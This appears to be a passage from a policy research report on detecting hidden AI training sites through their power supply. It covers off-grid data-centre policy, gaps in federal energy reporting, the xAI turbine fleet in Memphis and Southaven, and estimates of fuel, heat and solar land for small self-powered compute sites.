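An AI developer would find it harder than a miner to rely on seasonal power. Each mining machine earns money on its own, so Ben could shut down for several days and lose only those days' income. A training run can also be paused, but it finishes later. A run planned for two years would take about four if it relied on a dam that produced enough power for only half the year, unless the developer had twice as many chips or another source of power for the dry months. George and colleagues also suggest that AI data centres may be less mobile than mining farms, which would make it harder to move them between provinces to follow the rainy season.

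But AI developers may have a wider choice of power sources. Miners need very cheap electricity to make a profit, so they went to the dams that authorities in Yunnan later searched. A developer who valued a secret model highly could pay for more expensive power almost anywhere, so inspectors would have to check many more kinds of generator.

Jiangsu's method would be difficult to apply to AI training. Mining machines exchange short messages with pools, so investigators can look for connections to those pools. A single large AI site could train a model with little outside traffic. If a training run were split among many sites, the updates they exchanged might be noticeable at a remote dam, but investigators would have no equivalent of the list of known pools to check the traffic against.

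Bitcoin's public records also let anyone estimate the hashrate, the total computing power of the world's miners, from how quickly they solve the puzzles that mining requires. The hashrate hit a low in late June 2021 and had more than tripled by late December, so observers knew that many machines were running again somewhere. They could not detect secret AI training this way, because it doesn't add to any public total.

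Yunnan and Jiangsu could also order power plants and telecoms companies to cooperate. Researchers abroad had to rely on data that mining pools chose to share. For two months, that data showed Chinese mining at zero, though much of it had probably continued.

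## Government policies that encourage data centres to supply their own power

The US government has asked AI companies to arrange their own electricity, whereas Chinese officials searched for power plants that supplied cryptocurrency miners and ordered them to stop. On 4 March 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the new supply their data centres need, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*. If many law-abiding companies run private power plants, inspectors can no longer treat such a plant as a warning sign.

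### What the companies agreed to

Under the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, companies commit to paying the full cost of the new generation they need, whether they build the plants or buy power from others. They also commit to paying for the lines and substations that serve them. They agree to negotiate separate rates with utilities and to pay those rates even if they don't use the power. Finally, they pledge to hire and train local people and to make backup generators available during shortages.

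Most of the pledge assumes that a data centre stays on the grid. An off-grid site has no utility rates to negotiate, and its backup generators can't supply anyone else. But a company that built an off-grid plant would still meet the commitment to provide new supply, and the pledge doesn't require a grid connection. Trump had described something similar in the State of the Union address a week earlier, telling tech companies that they could build power plants "as part of their factory". The pledge also doesn't require companies to report how much electricity a site uses.

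In practice, a company has four options. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) distinguishes them by type of grid connection. The last column applies the EIA's reporting rule for plants of 1 MW or more.

| Arrangement | What the utility can measure | Must the power plant report to the EIA? |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from a new plant elsewhere on the grid | The site's whole demand | Yes |
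| Build a plant on the site and also draw from the grid | The difference between demand and on-site generation | Yes |
| Build a plant on the site and use the grid only to sell surplus power | The surplus | Yes |
| Build an off-grid site | Nothing | No |

Even a small grid connection keeps a site in the federal inventory. Holbrook and colleagues give the example of a 1,000 MW data centre with 1,200 MW of its own generation and permission to import only 250 MW. A regulator who looked only at the connection record would think the site was a quarter of its actual size, but the EIA would still have a record of the 1,200 MW plant. A site with no grid connection would appear in neither record.

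The pledge isn't binding. Ari Peskoe, who directs an electricity law programme at Harvard, called it unenforceable in Inside Climate News' *Few Details on Trump’s Plan for Self-Powered Data Centers*. *Trump expands pledge aimed at shielding consumers from energy cost hikes* (Boak, 2026) reports that on 23 July the White House announced nearly 200 more parties had joined, including utilities, data centre developers and 23 Republican governors. The administration says the pledge now covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure is based on the electricity that participating utilities sell to all their customers, so it doesn't measure how many data centres generate their own.

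### Household bills and the wait for a connection

Politicians mainly want to protect households from higher bills. When a utility builds lines or power stations for a data centre, regulators often let it recover the cost from all its customers. *Unpacking President Trump’s Directive to Big Tech* (Hitchcock, 2026) cites an estimate that customers in seven states faced $4.3 billion of extra costs in 2024 for transmission projects serving data centres. Boak reports that the consultancy ICF expects rising electricity demand to add 15% to 40% to monthly bills by 2030.

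Private power may not solve this. In *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills*, Rissman and Gimon (2026) argue that data centres will raise energy costs because they leave the grid and burn gas. Hitchcock also cites a study for Amazon that found large customers can lower other people's bills if they pay more than it costs to serve them. If that view prevailed, governments would have a reason to keep data centres connected to the grid.

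Companies care more about speed. Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centres and power projects, reports in *Bypassing the Grid* that a grid connection can take as long as seven years. Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for an off-grid site with 1,000 MW of computers costs about $5 billion, and that AI services running there can bring in $100 billion a year. Cleanview estimates annual revenue of $10–12 billion. Even at Cleanview's figure, the plant would cost about five or six months' revenue, so a company that can sell the computing has little reason to wait years for the grid.

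Developers began moving to private power before the pledge existed because they faced long waits for a grid connection. Cleanview found that developers announced 90% of the projects on its list in 2025 alone. The pledge officially endorsed what companies were already doing, and they would still have their main reason for doing it if the pledge were withdrawn.

### How much private power exists

Cleanview's February 2026 list contains 46 data centres that plan to generate power behind the meter. Their combined capacity is 56,000 MW, about 30% of all planned data centre capacity in the United States. For comparison, developers planned to add 86,000 MW of large power plants to the US grid in 2026, according to the EIA's *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026). The 86,000 MW excludes off-grid plants.

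By September 2026, Holbrook and colleagues had counted 75,000 MW of firm equipment orders for AI sites with their own power, including about 20,000 MW ordered between April and June. Far less of that capacity is running, and they expect private plants to supply about 3,000 MW of American computing capacity by the end of 2026. That is enough for about three million H100s, using Parshall's figure of 1 kW per chip before cooling.

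Many of the planned sites may never open. Cleanview notes that developers often pursue several projects while intending to build only one, although it found specific equipment deals at about two-thirds of the sites on its list. Hitchcock reports that two-thirds of US gas power projects in development had not yet secured a turbine manufacturer.

Neither headline total separates off-grid sites from those that keep a grid connection. Inside Climate News uses "behind the meter" only for plants with no grid connection, while most of the industry also uses it for plants that have one. Holbrook and colleagues name several large off-grid projects. OpenAI was about to open a campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with 1,400 MW of computing capacity and more than 500 gas engines. Google is installing 930 MW of off-grid turbines in Armstrong County, and a campus for Anthropic in Texas will have over 1,500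 MW of off-grid generation. Each is dozens of times the size of a site with 10,000 H100s.

Some sites will be off-grid for only a few years, because many developers plan to run on their own generators until the utility connects them and then keep the generators as backup. Utility records would still not cover those years. If the connection took seven years, a developer could finish a two-year training run of the kind Parshall studied long before the utility installed a meter.

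### Rules that make disconnection attractive

Congress has been slow to turn the pledge into law. Twyman reports in *Trump, GOP governors pledge ratepayer protections from data centers* that a House committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act by 52 votes to 0 in July 2026. The act would require state regulators to consider making data centres pay for their own electricity and infrastructure, but the regulators could decide against it. A data centre could comply by paying its utility more instead of generating its own power.

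Another bill, the DATA Act, would directly favour off-grid supply. Introduced in the Senate in January 2026, it would exempt private off-grid electricity facilities from regulation by the Department of Energy and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), according to *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a report by the law firm Troutman. They would also be exempt from the grid's reliability standards. Only fully isolated systems supplying new customers would qualify, according to a summary by Introl, a company that serves the industry, so even a small grid connection would disqualify a site. The EIA is part of the Department of Energy, so the exemption might also make it harder for the agency to demand data from off-grid plants, depending on the final wording.

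New Hampshire already has a similar law. Since late 2025, companies there have been able to generate, transmit and sell power without regulatory oversight if their facilities are not connected to the grid.

Texas has added duties for large customers that stay connected to the grid. Under Senate Bill 6, in force since June 2025, sites with a demand of 75 MW or more must tell the grid operator if their backup generators could cover at least half of that demand. In an emergency, the operator can order them to use those generators or cut their demand. A separate Texas law requires a review of certain deals in which a data centre takes power from a plant that used to supply the grid. In May 2026, the state regulator approved an arrangement between a 1,099 MW gas plant and a 760 MW data centre in Freestone County.

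These Texas rules give officials detailed information about connected sites, but they also make connecting to the grid more burdensome. Maura Yates, who runs an electricity services company, told Troutman that large companies can afford to look for routes with less regulation.

Rules about power plants built beside data centres could have the same effect. In November 2024 FERC voted 2–1 to reject a deal that would have let Amazon use about 960 MW from a neighbouring nuclear plant to reduce its utility bill. PJM, which runs the grid in most of 13 states, used to let data centres subtract any amount of on-site generation from the grid service they paid for, but in early 2026 it was seeking to cap that amount at 50 MW. The cap would stop large users from avoiding their share of grid costs, but it would also give a company with a big enough plant a reason to disconnect from the grid instead of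 paying for capacity it seldom used.

In October 2025 the Department of Energy told FERC to standardise how customers above 20 MW connect to the grid. FERC has since issued a decision on data centre connections, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. Regulators can't use connection rules to identify a site that never applies for a connection.

### Whether private power still looks suspicious

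Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that such policies "may normalize" off-grid supply is an inference. The Inside Climate News article they cite came out on the day of the signing and covers household costs and regulation. It contains no evidence about whether anyone would be less likely to notice a hidden site.

For very large sites the inference is reasonable. Cleanview says private power at data centres was a curiosity only a year before its report. Bankers, equipment suppliers and local officials who have since seen several such projects have less reason to ask about the next one. Inspectors also have more suppliers to check. Holbrook and colleagues counted 22 manufacturers with orders of several hundred megawatts for off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year earlier.

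But there are still few enough of these projects for inspectors to visit every one. Cleanview lists 46, compared with the 235,000 possible hosts in Parshall's study. Even if the list grew tenfold, visiting them all would take less than 2% as many inspections as OSHA carries out in a year.

The normalisation of on-site power matters less for smaller sites because private generators of that size were already common. Before the pledge, a power plant big enough for 10,000 H100s would not have looked unusual at a large refinery, and a 16-chip site could run on an ordinary backup generator.

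Legal exemptions could hamper verification more than the familiarity of off-grid plants. At present, an inspector who finds a large gas plant with no permit has a reason to investigate. If off-grid plants could lawfully operate without dealing with any regulator, a missing record would no longer be a reason to investigate. New Hampshire's law partly does this by removing utility oversight, although plants that burn fuel can still need air permits.

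### Permits, pipelines and equipment orders

For now, private power projects leave plenty of records. Cleanview built its list from permits and equipment deals because press releases were unreliable. Many releases mentioned renewable energy, but about three-quarters of the generating equipment Cleanview could identify runs on natural gas.

These records are more open to the public than those for sites on the grid, because people can often read an application for an air permit but not most contracts between data centres and utilities. In Virginia, a data centre that relied entirely on its own gas plant could avoid the state's utility regulator, Inside Climate News reports, but it would still need an air permit and local land-use approval.

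Officials examine a plant more closely if it has a higher potential to emit, meaning the pollution it would produce if it ran at full power all year. Most gas plants of this kind need a full federal review if they could emit 250 US tons or more of any one pollutant a year, and a separate federal operating permit from 100 tons. The limits are lower in places with poor air quality. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a 250 MW gas plant with good pollution controls would emit about 241 tons a year of nitrogen oxides, the gases that most often determine the level of review.

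At the same rate, a 16 MW plant would emit about 15 tons. A site with 10,000 H100s would therefore usually need only a state or county permit, and states and counties decide which small sources to exempt. States also differ in how they treat temporary generators, which is the issue in a dispute over xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven.

Permit applications can reveal how a data centre plans to generate its power, as they did for Project Jupiter, a campus that Oracle is developing in New Mexico. In November 2025 the developer applied to build two gas plants, each with proposed emissions just below the 250-ton limit. One application listed 54 turbines with a capacity of about 1,677 MW. The state regulator considered the margin too small to enforce, so the developer lowered the proposed emissions slightly. After 7,155 public comments, the developer withdrew both applications in April 2026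 and switched to fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. The state's supreme court suspended the new permit process in August. By then, the type and capacity of the planned generators were public, although the pipeline to supply them had not been built.

Cleaner equipment can get a permit with much less scrutiny. A proposed 560 MW fuel-cell plant in Texas received its permit in less than four weeks, for a $900 fee. Holbrook and colleagues warn that such a permit doesn't prove the project has a tenant, financing or a gas supply. Inspectors who relied on permits would therefore have to rule out some projects that had not been built.

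Gas contracts help separate real projects from speculative ones. Energy Transfer, a pipeline company, agreed to supply a campus called Hubbard with enough gas for about 750 MW of engines, while the campus's pending air permit covered 5,230 MW. Either the developer needs more gas contracts or it asked for a much larger permit than it will use. A verifier could also look for sites that receive more gas than their declared computing would require.

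These records come mostly from companies that want lenders, tenants and suppliers to believe in their projects. An operator trying to hide a site would have no such motive and might build without a permit. A domestic regulator would then have to find the plant without these records, but would have legal grounds to act once it did. Foreign governments can read many American permits, but they can't rely on a rival to publish accurate ones for a secret site.

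### Closing the gap in federal energy data

The EIA's survey of electricity output and fuel use covers about 14,700 plants. Like the EIA's generator inventory, it leaves out plants with no grid connection, according to the agency's *Supporting Statement for Electric Power Surveys* (2026). An official could estimate how much power a connected site uses by subtracting its exports from its generation and adding its imports, but the EIA has none of these figures for off-grid sites.

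Most new reporting rules also depend on the grid. In July 2026, PJM proposed a registry of large electricity users (Aton, 2026, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*). FERC has approved a requirement for utilities to register customers that use more than 50 MW, according to a Taiwanese news report that draws on the legal news service JD Supra (商傳媒, 2026, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*). 50 MW can power about 31,000 H100s with cooling, so a site with 10,000 would be below the threshold even if it were connected to the grid.

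The same report states that Congress passed a bill on 1 December 2026 requiring the EIA to add computing sites to Form 861, its annual survey of the electricity industry. The survey's respondents are mainly utilities and other companies that sell or deliver power, so a data centre that generated electricity only for itself could still be missing from it.

The EIA's proposed survey would cover more data centres because its 1 MW threshold is based on computing capacity, not power source. The agency expects about 1,400 responses a year, beginning in 2027, according to Voltgrid News. In April 2026 the head of the EIA said the goal was a nationwide mandatory survey. But because the agency plans to publish only totals, a regulator enforcing an AI agreement would need separate authority to see individual sites' answers.

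The simplest remedy would be to remove the grid-connection condition from the EIA's annual generator inventory. The EIA already asks connected plants for their owner, exact coordinates, fuel and gas pipeline, and it publishes data from the inventory. If off-grid plants of 1 MW or more also had to report, the inventory would cover any self-powered site with more than about 600 H100s. The smallest sites in Parshall's study would still be far below the threshold.

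An operator could ignore the duty to report, so the EIA would also need an independent source of information, and it may already have one. In February 2026 the agency received emergency approval to collect state inventories of generators with air permits. The approval ran until the end of August, and the EIA requested another three years in its *Agency Information Collection Proposed Extension* (2026). The agency mainly wanted to find backup generators missing from its records, but the inventories could also reveal off-grid gas plants that had permits and had not reported. They would not reveal plants built without a permit, or solar plants, which need no air permit because they burn nothing.

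## xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Elon Musk's AI company xAI has twice run a large gas plant for months without an air permit, first in Memphis, Tennessee, and then in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. Outsiders had to work out the size of both plants without most of the official records that usually describe a power station. xAI is now part of SpaceX and calls itself SpaceXAI.

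The plants power two Memphis data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, where xAI has trained and run its chatbot, Grok. Colossus 1 also buys electricity from the grid. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Memphis utility was supplying Colossus 1 with 150 MW in May 2025 and expected to add another 150 MW that autumn. Those figures exclude the turbines' output. xAI burns the gas for Colossus 2 in Mississippi and sends the electricity into Tennessee, so a different state regulates the power plant.

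### Counting turbines in Memphis

The local chamber of commerce announced Colossus 1 in June 2024 but said little about how xAI would run it. Residents were the first to notice rows of gas turbines, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. In August 2024 the centre, a legal non-profit, asked the county health department for any permits covering the site, and the department found none. xAI applied for a permit to run 15 turbines in January 2025.

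The application covered fewer than half of the turbines at the site. The law centre arranged a flight over the plant with SouthWings, a group that flies for environmental organisations, and photographs taken in April showed 35 turbines. Memphis's mayor said that only 15 of them were running. The centre then arranged a second flight with a thermal camera, which can distinguish running turbines from idle ones by the heat of their exhaust, and found more than 30 running.

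In June the law centre threatened to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and xAI began removing turbines. The county approved the permit for 15 turbines on 2 July. According to one count, 24 were still on the site that month. By 19 October a satellite picture showed 12. The Federation of American Scientists identified them by their round exhaust stacks, square air filters and arrangement in neat rows facing the same way.

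The Federation concluded that xAI was now complying with its permit, but the missing turbines may have moved. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* reports, citing one of the centre's lawyers, that dozens disappeared from Memphis at about the time similar ones began to appear in Southaven. Because these turbines sit on trailers, a falling count at one site doesn't prove that a company is generating less power overall.

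### From three turbines to 69 in Southaven

xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech bought a former power plant site in Southaven in July 2025. The best record of the site's first months is the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026), which began a lawsuit against xAI and draws on emails between the company's consultant and Mississippi's environmental regulator. The non-profit newsroom Floodlight describes its January 2026 drone survey in *'A different set of rules'*. Rozier obtained a turbine count for May from the regulator and reported it in *Elon Musk's xAI adds more unpermitted gas generators for data centers*.

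| Date | Temporary turbines | Capacity | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August 2025 | 3 | 39 MW | Consultant's email (NAACP) |
| 31 October 2025 | 18 | 400.5 MW | Aerial photograph and emails (NAACP) |
| Late January 2026 | 27 | At least 495 MW | Drone pictures (Floodlight); capacity from court papers |
| 7 April 2026 | At least 27 | At least 495 MW | Satellite picture (NAACP) |
| Early May 2026 | 46 | Not given | Regulator's count (Rozier) |
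| June 2026 | 60 | Not given | Regulator's count (Scientific American) |
| July 2026 | 69 | About 1,775 MW | Regulator's count (Scientific American) |

Capacity grew faster than the number of turbines. If the July figure covers only the temporary machines, the 42 that xAI added in 2026 averaged about 30 MW each, compared with 18 MW for the first 27. An observer who counted turbines without identifying the models would have badly underestimated the growth. Capacity is somewhat uncertain even when the models are known. The ratings in the NAACP's complaint imply about 355 MW for the first 18 turbines, but xAI's consultant put them at 400.5 MW.

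Outsiders' counts of the turbines were also too low in the spring. In early May the NAACP's lawyers asked the court to stop the turbines after learning of 33. The regulator then told Mississippi Today, a local newsroom, that there were 46. xAI had added 19 since 25 March but had told the regulator only that week. The regulator said the company had no duty to report new ones. In July, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a count of 59 from the regulator's emails.

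xAI meant to replace this fleet with a permanent plant. It applied in January 2026 to install 41 permanent turbines, and the state granted the permit on 10 March, six days after the company signed the White House pledge. Wittenberg (2026), in *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*, gives the permanent plant's capacity as 1,200 MW and says that roughly 20 turbines were already powering Colossus 2 that day. The state's permit board upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to Ireland (2026), in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX’s Turbines in Southaven*.

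On 30 July, xAI's subsidiary signed an agreement with the state to retire all 69 temporary turbines as the permanent ones start up. Thirteen could run past their original 12-month limit until the end of 2026, and the newest could stay until July 2027. At the end of August the company said it had shut down 11 (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*), a claim that another thermal flight could check.

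### Which turbines were running

Two thermal surveys of Southaven show how much the number of turbines on a site can differ from the number in use. On 31 October 2025, at least nine of the 18 were running. Of those nine, five were 13 MW models and four were larger ones that the NAACP rates at 22 to 25 MW, so together they could have produced about 150 to 165 MW, around 40% of the capacity on the site.

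Five days later, the consultant told the regulator that all the turbines of the two main models were operating with pollution controls. Both accounts could be true, because an operator may run only some turbines at a time and keep the rest in reserve, and a thermal image shows only one moment.

Floodlight's drone images showed 15 of the 27 turbines running in late January, which this time agreed closely with the written record. Public records showed that 18 had been in use since November, and the consultant had said in December that the other nine would not run until workers had fitted their pollution controls. The records identified the turbines that were ready to run, and the drone images added how many were actually running.

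Neither survey measured electricity. A thermal picture shows that a turbine is hot, but it doesn't directly show whether it is running at full or half power. Estimating how much electricity the site used over a month would take many flights, or readings from the gas supply. Ordinary satellite photographs in February, March and April confirmed that at least 27 turbines were still there, but didn't show which ones were running.

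### What the neighbours noticed

The Southern Environmental Law Center says that noise complaints in November 2025 were the first public sign of turbines running in Southaven, but residents may have noticed them earlier. Our Tupelo's *Public gives resounding no to proposed xAI Southaven permit* (2026) reports that residents raised concerns about the noise over the summer, and the first three turbines arrived on 1 August. By either account, neighbours knew about the plant before xAI applied for a permit in January.

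In February, reporters heard the plant's constant hum near homes less than a mile away. In March, an acoustics firm estimated that the low-frequency noise could be four to 16 times as loud as the usual background in a quiet suburb, depending on the distance. xAI had wrapped its fence in black fabric and built a $7 million sound wall, which did little to muffle the noise, according to Scientific American.

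Noise is good evidence that large machines are running, and neighbours can report whether they stop at night. But residents couldn't count turbines by ear, and a factory or an ordinary power station can also make noise all night. The complaints were useful because people with cameras and lawyers learned from them where to look.

Air measurements were harder to interpret. Taylor Logsdon, a resident, set up three monitors. Over four months, fine particle levels around the house exceeded the federal daily health standard about a third of the time, but the readings didn't show how much came from the plant. In Memphis, a study using NASA data found that nitrogen dioxide, a gas that turbines emit, rose by 3% after xAI arrived. The city has many other sources of the gas, so a change that small wouldn't show how many turbines a company was running.

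### Whether a turbine on a trailer needs a permit

The US Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a large stationary source of air pollution. The NAACP estimates that the first 27 turbines in Southaven could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, roughly seven times the threshold for a full federal review. The legal argument was therefore about whether the turbines counted as stationary.

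Mississippi's regulator told xAI in writing that its Southaven turbines would not need a permit. xAI had told the agency about its plans in July 2025, before the first turbines arrived. The agency considered the turbines mobile because each sat on a trailer, and temporary because each would stay for less than 12 months. The state's rules do exempt mobile sources. County officials in Memphis had also held that temporary turbines needed no permit.

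The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed. Under its standards, a turbine is stationary if it doesn't propel itself while working, even if it sits on a vehicle. In a new rule in January 2026, the agency said that portable and temporary turbines could need permits too, and warned that exempting them might leave them with no emission standards. Mississippi replied that the rule left permitting decisions to the states. The EPA referred Floodlight's questions about enforcement to state and local authorities instead of answering them.

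The NAACP sued xAI in April 2026, asking a federal court to stop the turbines until xAI had permits, require pollution controls, and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June the Justice Department took xAI's side and called the data centre "a matter of paramount national security" (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*). In October the judge, Debra Brown, let the department join the case but refused to let it end the suit. The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has the power to end the suit (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*).

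On 30 October Brown rejected xAI's own request to dismiss the case. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brown found the regulator had told xAI about the exemption, but that the court didn't have to follow the regulator's reading. The plant was not a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi had adopted. The court has yet to decide whether to impose penalties or order xAI to stop the turbines.

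The exemption also kept the plant out of the public record. A company applying for a permit in Mississippi must state its expected emissions, and for a large new source the public can read and comment on the application before construction. xAI's first turbines reached Southaven five and a half months before it applied for any permit, and the application covered only the permanent turbines. In Memphis, xAI applied about seven months after announcing the site, and its application listed 15 turbines, fewer than half the number the aerial photographs later showed.

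The consultant's emails supplied some of the missing information, including the models, arrival dates and pollution controls of the early turbines. That is much of what an inspector would want to know. But xAI could choose when to tell the regulator about new turbines, and outsiders first had to obtain the emails.

Some information came out because SpaceX had sold shares to the public. SpaceX disclosed in its stock-market filing that Anthropic, another AI developer, would rent about 325,000 chips across the two data centres. Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026) reports that the company told investors about possible fines of up to $6.1 million two weeks before the regulator released the details. A privately owned operator could have kept both facts from the public for longer.

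### From connected turbines to working chips

Epoch AI, which estimates the computing power of large data centres from satellite pictures and public records, used the turbines to judge whether the chips in Colossus 2 were working. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch as saying that the battery facility looked complete, the turbines looked connected, and little construction continued around them. From this and earlier posts by Musk, Epoch concluded that 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips were operational.

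The pictures suggested that the site had enough power to run the chips. The exact number of chips probably came from Musk, since the pictures couldn't show the inside of the building. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reached the same figure by estimating that Colossus 2 had 200 MW of cooling, enough for about 110,000 GB200s, according to The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic*. The agreement is encouraging, but Musk's public statements may have influenced both estimates.

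The number of turbines gives only a wide range for the number of chips. SemiAnalysis's figures imply about 1.8 kW per chip. At that rate, all 18 turbines on the site in October 2025 could have powered about 220,000 chips, while the nine that were certainly running could have powered 85,000 to 90,000. The estimate of 110,000 falls between the two. To narrow the range, an observer would need to know how much power the turbines were producing and whether Colossus 2 also drew power from the grid.

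Turbine counts gave stronger evidence against an exaggerated claim. On 17 January 2026, Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operational as the first gigawatt (1,000 MW) training cluster. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that satellite pictures showed only 350 MW of cooling. The 27 turbines then in Southaven could generate about 495 MW at full power, about half of what Musk described.

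By August 2026, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimated that the site had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW of power for its computers. The estimate drew on satellite and drone pictures, the visible cooling equipment and company statements. Epoch AI (2026) says about 80% of its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which here is a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW. The 946 MW figure is what the site could use, and the chips may often draw less.

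The 1,775 MW of turbines in Southaven in July was nearly twice Epoch's August estimate. Cooling would account for some of the difference. xAI may also have wanted spare turbines or been preparing for more chips. Rozier reports that the plant powers both Memphis data centres. An observer who estimated the number of chips at Colossus 2 from the total turbine capacity would have greatly overestimated it. Turbine capacity is more useful as an upper limit on the power the company could generate itself.

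### Why xAI was easier to watch than a hidden site

xAI never tried to hide its data centres. The chamber of commerce announced both of them, Musk boasted about their size, and in late October 2026 Musk announced two more in Southaven, according to Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven*. The company was less open about its turbines, but observers always knew roughly where to point their cameras. Their success shows that outsiders can measure a known site, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

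The Southaven plant's location also drew attention to it. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. A plant far from any homes would have led to fewer noise complaints and probably no objections at a public hearing.

The observers also had the right to fly planes and drones near the turbines, request official emails and sue in federal court, even while the state defended xAI and the Justice Department tried to end the case. A foreign government investigating a secret site would have none of these rights. It could still have counted at least 27 turbines in satellite photographs, but it would have lacked the emails and the low-altitude thermal pictures that showed which ones were in use.

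The turbines were also easy to spot because there were so many of them. One of Southaven's larger turbines could power a site with 10,000 H100s, so observers would have to find one trailer instead of 69.

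## The fuel, exhaust and heat of a 10,000-chip site with its own generators

A site with 10,000 H100s needs about 16 MW including cooling, less than a hundredth of the turbine capacity that xAI had in Southaven in July 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten consider concealment from power monitoring "relatively straightforward at any scale", because an operator can leave the grid. Parshall instead expects to find evidence in the plant's own energy balance, because the fuel going in still has to match the electricity, products and exhaust coming out, and someone can check whether it does.

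Neither paper calculates how much fuel a site this size would burn, or how much exhaust and heat it would produce. The calculations are simple, and their results can be compared with suppliers' records and with what satellites can measure.

### Gas, diesel and heat

Engineers describe a generator by its heat rate, the fuel energy it burns to make one kilowatt-hour (kWh) of electricity. American figures use British thermal units (Btu). One kWh equals 3,412 Btu, so a perfect generator would have a heat rate of 3,412. EIA's *Average Tested Heat Rates by Prime Mover and Energy Source* gives 2024 averages of 8,924 for gas engines and 10,999 for gas turbines, which correspond to efficiencies of 38% and 31%. For a site that runs steadily on gas engines:

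- 16,000 kW × 24 hours = 384,000 kWh of electricity a day
- 384,000 kWh × 8,924 Btu = 3.43 billion Btu of fuel a day
- 3.43 billion Btu ÷ 1,037 Btu per cubic foot = 3.3 million cubic feet of gas a day

Turbines would need 4.1 million cubic feet of gas a day. Burning gas releases about 53 kg of carbon dioxide per million Btu. The engines would burn 143 million Btu an hour and emit about 7,600 kg of carbon dioxide an hour, while turbines would emit about 9,300 kg. These estimates are probably low, because the EIA's averages are for machines at full load, and generators burn more fuel per kWh below full load.

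Diesel engines have an average heat rate of 10,512 Btu per kilowatt-hour in the same data. Diesel contains about 137,400 Btu per US gallon, so the site would burn 29,400 gallons (111,000 litres) a day. If a road tanker carries 9,000 gallons, the site would need three or four deliveries a day, or about 2,400 over a two-year training run. Diesel also contains more carbon per unit of energy than gas, so emissions would rise to about 12,400 kg of carbon dioxide an hour.

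A site that generates its own power also releases much more heat. A data centre on the grid gives off about as much heat as the electricity it uses, here 16 MW. A site that makes the same electricity with its own engines burns fuel at a rate of 42 MW, or 52 MW with turbines, and all of that energy eventually leaves the site. About a tenth of it escapes in the water vapour that burning gas produces, and the rest warms the air and the equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of satellite detection includes only the computers' heat, about 10 MW, so it omits most of the heat an off-grid site would release.

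All these quantities rise and fall in proportion to the number of chips:

| | 1,000 H100s (1.6 MW) | 10,000 H100s (16 MW) | 100,000 H100s (160 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas a day, cubic feet | 330,000–410,000 | 3.3–4.1 million | 33–41 million |
| Carbon dioxide an hour from gas | 760–930 kg | 7,600–9,300 kg | 76,000–93,000 kg |
| Total heat, gas-powered | 4–5 MW | 42–52 MW | 420–520 MW |
| Diesel deliveries, if used instead | One every three days | Three or four a day | About 33 a day |
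| Land for solar panels, if used instead | 0.14–0.22 km² | 1.4–2.2 km² | 14–22 km² |

### Running on sunlight

Solar panels need no fuel and produce no exhaust, so they remove most of the traces in the table, but they take up a lot of land. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) sizes a solar plant for a 627 MW data centre in West Texas, where panels produce on average 28.4% of their rated output. It assumes all the electricity passes through a battery that loses a fifth of it. The plant needs panels rated at 4.3 times the data centre's load and a 10-hour battery rated at 1.44 times the load.

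For a 16 MW site, that means 69 MW of panels and a 23 MW battery that stores 230 MWh. Solar farms usually take up five to eight acres per megawatt, so the panels would cover 1.4 to 2.2 square kilometres. That is 700 to 1,100 times the area of the data centre itself, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at roughly 2,000 square metres. A cloudier place would need more.

Cost would not rule out running the site on solar power with batteries. S&P Global puts that at $130 per MWh, compared with $61 for an efficient gas plant. At those prices, electricity for the 16 MW site would cost about $18 million a year instead of $8.5 million, though a small plant would probably cost more per MWh than the large ones S&P Global priced. Based on a scaled-down version of Cleanview's revenue estimate, 10 MW of computers could earn $100–120 million a year, so the extra cost is less than a tenth of revenue.

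The weather is a bigger problem for the operator. S&P Global sized the system for average conditions, so it would produce too little power during several cloudy days in a row. The operator would then have to pause the training or burn fuel.

Ordinary satellite pictures would easily show a solar field this large, but many solar farms are that size. This one would be unusual because it had no power line to the public grid, and an analyst would have to check for that.

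### Who would have a record

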